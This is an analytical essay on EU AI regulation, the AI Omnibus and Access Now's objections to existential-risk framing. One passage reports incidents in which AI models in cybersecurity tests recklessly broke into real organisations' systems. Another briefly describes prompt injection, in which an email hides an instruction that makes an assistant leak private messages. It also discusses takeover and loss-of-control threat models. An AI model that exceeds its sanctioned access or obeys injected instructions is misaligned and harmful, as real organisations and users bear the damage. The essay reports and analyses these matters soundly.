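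The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal for the AI Omnibus, would have abolished registration for exempt systems. There was a reasonable case for the change, since a company with a harmless tool has to register it merely because it is used in a listed area. The provider would still have had to document its assessment, but an authority can only request an assessment if it knows the tool exists.

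On 10 February 2026, Access Now published a joint open letter against the deletion of Article 49(2). The letter also appears on Leufer's staff profile. The signatories urged legislators "in the strongest possible terms" to keep the article because it stops providers from circumventing the Act's core obligations. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March and the text it had agreed with the Council on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved that text on 29 June, and the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

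The legislators kept the duty to register. In the law's preamble, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", which is close to the campaigners' reasoning, although it is hard to tell how much their letter contributed. The legislators did shorten the form, so providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the countries where they offer the system. A trade union could look up the imaginary CV reader and learn that its maker considers it a narrow procedural task, but the entry would not include the maker's reasons.

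The AI Omnibus also weakened one of the few duties that applied regardless of risk. Article 4 had required every provider and professional user of AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

### Sixteen months more

The main purpose of the AI Omnibus was to delay duties under the AI Act. Those for Annex III uses, including recruitment, will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices, the start date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

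The legislators' reason was that the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. Without standards, a company has to guess what counts as adequate accuracy or oversight and may have to redo the work later. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups, also found significant hurdles. The sample is small, and some participants would have to pay for compliance. But the study supports the legislators' account, and rules protect people poorly when nobody can yet apply them consistently.

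The delay will have lasting effects, though. High-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. The AI Omnibus clarifies that this exemption also covers new copies of an existing model. A company that first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the duties. Frequent software updates will probably bring many such tools under the rules eventually, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A rights-based law would have had less reason to wait, because a rejected job applicant can ask an employer for an explanation without a technical standard being in place.

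### Weighing benefits against rights

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, thinks the Act is not risk-based enough. In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) supports the risk-based approach but argues that important parts of the Act do not follow it. He says the legislators did not weigh risks against benefits, had little empirical evidence for their categories, and classified whole types of use in advance instead of judging individual cases. He believes the Act contains the tools to fix this. Ebers acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, and states that the views are his own.

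His point about benefits is serious. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Annex III includes software for deciding which emergency patients to treat first. If such software saved more lives than doctors and nurses could alone, rules that delayed it would lead to more deaths, and a calculation based only on the software's harms would leave out those deaths.

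Leufer answered on the podcast that one may balance a right against another right, but never against innovation. He accused lobbyists of using "innovation" sometimes for anything new and sometimes only for new things that are good. In the first sense, he said, Europe should want to stifle some innovation, such as new stalkerware. This is a fair criticism of a slogan, but it does not answer the case of the emergency patients. Their claim rests on the right to life, which Leufer's own rule allows to be balanced against other rights.

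The 2021 claim that human rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests" is harder to defend, because EU law routinely weighs business interests against other rights. The EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business and allows proportionate limits on most rights. The preamble to the AI Omnibus describes the bans added in 2026 as justified interferences with that freedom and with freedom of expression. The remaining argument is about who does the weighing. A legislature or court that limits a right has to show that the limit is necessary and leaves the essence of the right intact, whereas under Article 6(3) a company makes the first assessment of its own product.

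Ebers and Leufer agree that the fixed list is a weakness. Cabral similarly argues that, although a list gives businesses legal certainty, the Act lacks adequate means of revising it. The Commission may add uses only within the eight existing areas, so covering a danger outside them requires a new law. But Ebers's remedy, judging case by case, leads towards provisions like Article 6(3), which Leufer considered perhaps the worst amendment. Case-by-case judgement is more precise than a list, but it gives more power to whoever makes the judgement, initially the provider.

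### How different is the GDPR?

Another reply questions Leufer's model. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that, despite the rhetoric around them, rights in both the GDPR and the AI Act work in practice as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi's *What could possibly go wrong?* (2025) calls the risk-based approach a pillar of EU data protection law.

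Much in the GDPR supports this. An organisation has to carry out an impact assessment only if its processing is likely to create a high risk, and it has to tell people about a data breach only if the breach is likely to do so. It may also process data without consent for its "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them. The organisation first makes that comparison itself, much as a provider does under Article 6(3) of the AI Act.

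Hidvegi and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They quoted the EU's data protection authorities, who said during the GDPR negotiations that an organisation's compliance work may vary with risk but that people's rights apply whatever the risk. This distinction answers much of the 2025 criticism. A rejected applicant can demand a copy of her data whether legislators wanted to protect her dignity or only to keep the market orderly. But the distinction also means that the GDPR mixes the two approaches, so it is a weaker precedent for a purely rights-based law than the title of the 2021 article suggests.

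The GDPR is also limited, because it covers only personal data. Software that forecasts crime by neighbourhood may use none, and residents would then have no GDPR rights against it. Rights also depend on people using them. The applicant whose foreign degree went missing could have the blank cell corrected only if she knew it existed. High-risk duties apply before a sale and protect people who never complain. The impact assessments that Leufer and his colleagues wanted would have worked the same way.

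Hidvegi was more moderate about the Commission's proposal in her interview with the European AI & Society Fund. She said that the risk-based approach fell short of expectations but still included "very important safeguards". Legislators could address much of the objection without giving up risk categories. If they extended the right to an explanation in Article 86 to systems exempt under Article 6(3), the applicant could at least ask what part the CV reader had played in her rejection.

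## His objection to existential risk as a basis for AI policy

By 2024, Access Now was blaming the weakness of AI rules partly on people who campaign against existential risk. It made this argument mainly in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, published on 24 September 2024, two days after UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on technology. Leufer's staff profile lists the post, but colleagues may have helped to write it, so it is safest to treat its claims as the organisation's position, which he evidently shares.

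Most of the post is about other problems, such as industry pressure and exemptions for police and armies. One paragraph is about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence, and often calculation, to work out how to do the most good. Billionaires have funded much of its work on AI. Many of its members are longtermists, who think that decisions should give great weight to their effects on people in the far future.

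Access Now claimed that the risks this movement warns of will never materialise, that the movement's approach is utilitarian and conflicts with human rights, that the debate distracts from real harms, and that the situation suits companies that want to avoid regulation. These claims are largely independent; for example, a company could benefit from talk of extinction even if the danger were real.

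### Risks that "will never materialize"

In a later post, Access Now complained that "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize" was draining regulators' energy. Leufer had conceded on AI Myths in 2020 that nobody could refute such speculation. The post gives no reason for the stronger wording, and AI had become far more general since 2020.

The word "never" matters because time spent on an impossible danger is wasted. If the danger is merely unlikely, its severity also matters. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of an AI doomsday, is named for the principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability needed to justify attention.

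Some informed people still agree with Access Now about superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create it. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, disagrees. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he put the risk for the next year at about 10%.

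Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as thinking it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition or soon afterwards. That is a weaker claim than extinction, but if humanity permanently lost control of its future, it would still be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, even if most people survived.

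Christiano's figures are personal judgements. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Nobody can check such a number against a record of past takeovers. Nobody can check a forecast of "never" that way either, and it is a much more confident forecast.

The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 are a different kind of evidence. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic includes in released versions.

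Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Its automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and a wider search of 481 million found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide the behaviour, and it gave the evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation.

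These cases show that a model can break into real organisations when nobody intends it to, and that its developer may find out only later, from the transcripts. That is a small loss of control, but it is weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction. Testers had asked the models to attack computers and had wrongly told them that the targets were not real. The incidents are evidence of hacking ability and recklessness. To threaten humanity, a system would also need lasting goals that conflict with people's interests, a way to survive attempts to shut it down, and the means to kill or subdue people on a huge scale, and the incidents provide almost no evidence of these.

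### Extinction and the right to life

Access Now called even the more moderate effective altruist organisations "radically utilitarian" and their approach "fundamentally misaligned with human rights". Utilitarians judge an action by the total well-being it produces, so a large enough benefit to many people can outweigh a terrible harm to a few, whereas human rights limit when people can be harmed for the benefit of others.

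Longtermism makes the trade-offs more extreme. Suppose ten trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten million lives on average, so by this reckoning it is better than a measure that would certainly save a million people now. This could still be true even if lowering the risk required constant surveillance of every programmer.

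AlgorithmWatch, Access Now's partner in the coalition on the AI Act, also rejects this arithmetic. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that the probabilities come from polling experts about unprecedented events. They add that such calculations may neglect slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that could erode democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against a grave threat. AlgorithmWatch still takes long-term risks seriously, and the three argue that caring about future people doesn't require the longtermists' mathematics.

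Human rights law supports them on this. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion that killed 39 people at an Istanbul rubbish tip. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The court held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act, because governments must take reasonable steps against dangerous activities that they know threaten people's lives. If advanced AI could kill everyone, this duty would apply with great force even without counting people who have not yet been born.

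Utilitarians and defenders of rights can therefore agree that governments should prevent extinction but disagree about the means. A government that respects rights could require safety tests or stop a dangerous training run. It would have to show that monitoring researchers' private messages was necessary and proportionate before it began. A pure longtermist calculation contains no such limit, although many longtermists accept one.

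Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, agree that research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI pursue goals that suit people, expresses mainly utilitarian values. But they found that its advocates and their critics in AI ethics support many of the same policies. Others describe the movement's origins more harshly. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls it a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", the project of using technology to move beyond human limits. Access Now also mentioned links between fringe organisations and racist and eugenicist philosophies. These are reasons to examine who advises governments, but they do not help settle whether an AI system could escape control, which Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considers the more crucial issue.

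### Testing the distraction claim

Access Now also argued that focusing on speculative risks diverts public attention from the real harms of AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep writing style from affecting the results.

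Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how these headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group.

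| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 (five-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the UK and 1,500 in the US | Seriousness down 0.42, likelihood up 0.36 (ten-point scales) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 (five-point scale); seriousness up 0.11, likelihood up 0.07 (ten-point scales) |

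Only the February result is statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests, and it is evidence against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 in May narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

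This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about discrimination or deepfakes. The experiments could not show what years of such coverage would do. Hoes's claim in the University of Zurich's press release was more cautious than the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

Public concern also differs from the resource Access Now was worried about, because a survey respondent can become more anxious about two dangers at once, while a legislature has a fixed number of hours. In December 2023, negotiators spent three days settling the rules for general-purpose models and for police use of biometrics, among other matters, and time spent on one subject was unavailable for the other. Budgets are also limited. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots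 in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. This would count as a diversion only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

The available evidence on policy mostly goes against Access Now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported" in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They pointed to California, where the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check the California example. Häggström cites an analysis of 2023 in which attention and resources for AI ethics grew after warnings about extinction became prominent. He adds that too much else changed that year for anyone to identify the cause.

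Warnings of extinction may not even be good at capturing attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest themes.

By February 2025, Access Now itself was pointing to a different problem. *AI Action Summit*, its response to the Paris meeting of that name, described AI governance as "dominated by calls for deregulation". That description fits the AI Omnibus better, since extinction played no visible part in the decision to delay the high-risk duties.

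Policy work can also address both kinds of risk together. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about uncontrollable AI, has been a co-chair of Leufer's OECD group, the Expert Group on AI Futures. The group's ten priority risks, which the OECD published in November 2024, include invasive surveillance, worsening inequality and harm from failures to align AI systems with human values. The list doesn't necessarily reflect Leufer's own view, but it shows that the group treats long-term dangers as a proper subject for policy.

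### Loss of control in the EU's code of practice

Access Now has a better example in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and one of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks.

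The code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Fundamental rights have a weaker position, because providers must consider them when looking for further systemic risks but must fully assess discrimination only if they decide that it qualifies as a systemic risk.

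So the code does rank loss of control above most fundamental rights in one practical respect, since a provider has to analyse it in every case. It doesn't state that loss of control is worse or more likely. A sensible reason for the difference is that a developer can test whether a language model resists shutdown, but may never learn that an employer uses it to reject job applicants. The AI Act addresses discrimination mainly through its duties for high-risk systems, which cover that use directly.

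However, those duties don't start until December 2027, while the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. For more than two years, the Act requires developers of the most capable new models to consider the risk of losing control of them, but doesn't yet require the seller of a recruitment tool to manage the risk that it discriminates. This is close to the outcome Access Now feared, although nobody has shown that work on loss of control caused the gap.

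### Which companies benefit?

Access Now wrote that the threats to rights-based governance together suit "industry actors who would rather avoid strong regulatory interventions". Leufer had made a related point about OpenAI in June 2023. Perrigo (2023) obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and described its safety measures at length.

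Leufer, who reviewed the paper for TIME, summarised its message as "trust us to self-regulate". He found it confusing that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety work, yet refused when anyone proposed to make that work a legal minimum. The company had also wanted to keep tools that draft job descriptions or exam questions out of the high-risk category. Legislators later added an exemption, similar to the one now in Article 6(3), for systems that merely assist human decisions. Leufer said this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

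The documents show that OpenAI sought lighter duties in private while its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for regulation in public. They are poor evidence that the company used fear of extinction to lobby for those lighter duties. OpenAI wrote the paper months before that fear became prominent in politics, and the arguments TIME reported are about the company's safeguards and the usefulness of its products.

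The code of practice is a closer fit. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright. It accepted scrutiny of catastrophic risks but not of its training data. But Meta refused to sign any of the code, so not all companies find such rules convenient.

Proposals from the industry have since become much more demanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators at the leading laboratories. It would let governments block risky training, and might make a laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President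 Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

Sacks and Access Now both suspect that companies talk about existential risk out of self-interest, but Access Now thought such talk would help them escape strong rules, whereas Sacks thinks it helps them obtain rules they like. Amodei's plan is hard to describe as an escape from regulation, because a government could use it to stop Anthropic's own training. The suspicion of capture is more plausible for assessments and audits, which a rich company can afford more easily than a newcomer, than for a compulsory wait, which mainly disadvantages whoever is in the lead. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by applying the duties only above a high capability threshold and by barring companies from choosing their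 own evaluators.

Part of Access Now's complaint still holds. None of the measures in Amodei's outline would help an asylum seeker whom border police assess with emotion recognition, or a job applicant whom software wrongly rejects. A company can sincerely support strict rules on future models and still prefer that legislators not regulate its current customers.

### The dangers Leufer puts first

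Leufer's staff profile lists *Artificial Insecurity*, a three-part series that Access Now published in February 2026 about the "dodgy digital security practices" behind advanced AI tools. The series examines how large language models threaten the three classic aims of information security, with one part on each: confidentiality (only the right people can read data), integrity (nobody can improperly alter it) and availability (systems work when people need them).

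A language model does not need to be superintelligent to endanger the activists and journalists whom Access Now serves. One well-known weakness is that it receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of input, text. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in an email, and an assistant with access to the inbox may obey it and send private messages to a stranger, which could lead to a dissident's arrest.

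Security is also where the two agendas overlap most. If a model can break into three organisations by mistake, a government could use it to break in deliberately and identify a journalist's sources. Better containment, independent testing and prompt disclosure of incidents would protect that journalist and make a larger loss of control less likely.

The joint statement of June 2026 on AI in warfare concerns deaths that are already occurring. Its signatories demanded an immediate halt to the use of AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. They argued that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks, makes it harder to hold anyone accountable and risks facilitating violations of international law. Access Now warned that such systems are becoming a means of "rubber-stamping killing". If software proposes 100 targets in a day and one officer must approve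 them during an eight-hour shift, the officer has less than five minutes for each decision. The officer is formally in control but has little chance of noticing that a target is a civilian.

The AI Act does not help, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. In its 2024 post, Access Now had already criticised two UN resolutions on AI for covering only the "non-military domain".

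Supporters of military AI can answer that better analysis may spare civilians and that missile defences must react faster than a person can. The second point is a strong argument against halting every use, since intercepting a missile need not involve choosing a human target. On the first, fewer civilians may die if armies use the time they save to check each target more carefully, but the signatories fear that they will use it to attack more targets. People who worry about an AI takeover have a separate reason to support limits on military AI, because a system that already selects targets and directs weapons would face fewer obstacles to taking over.
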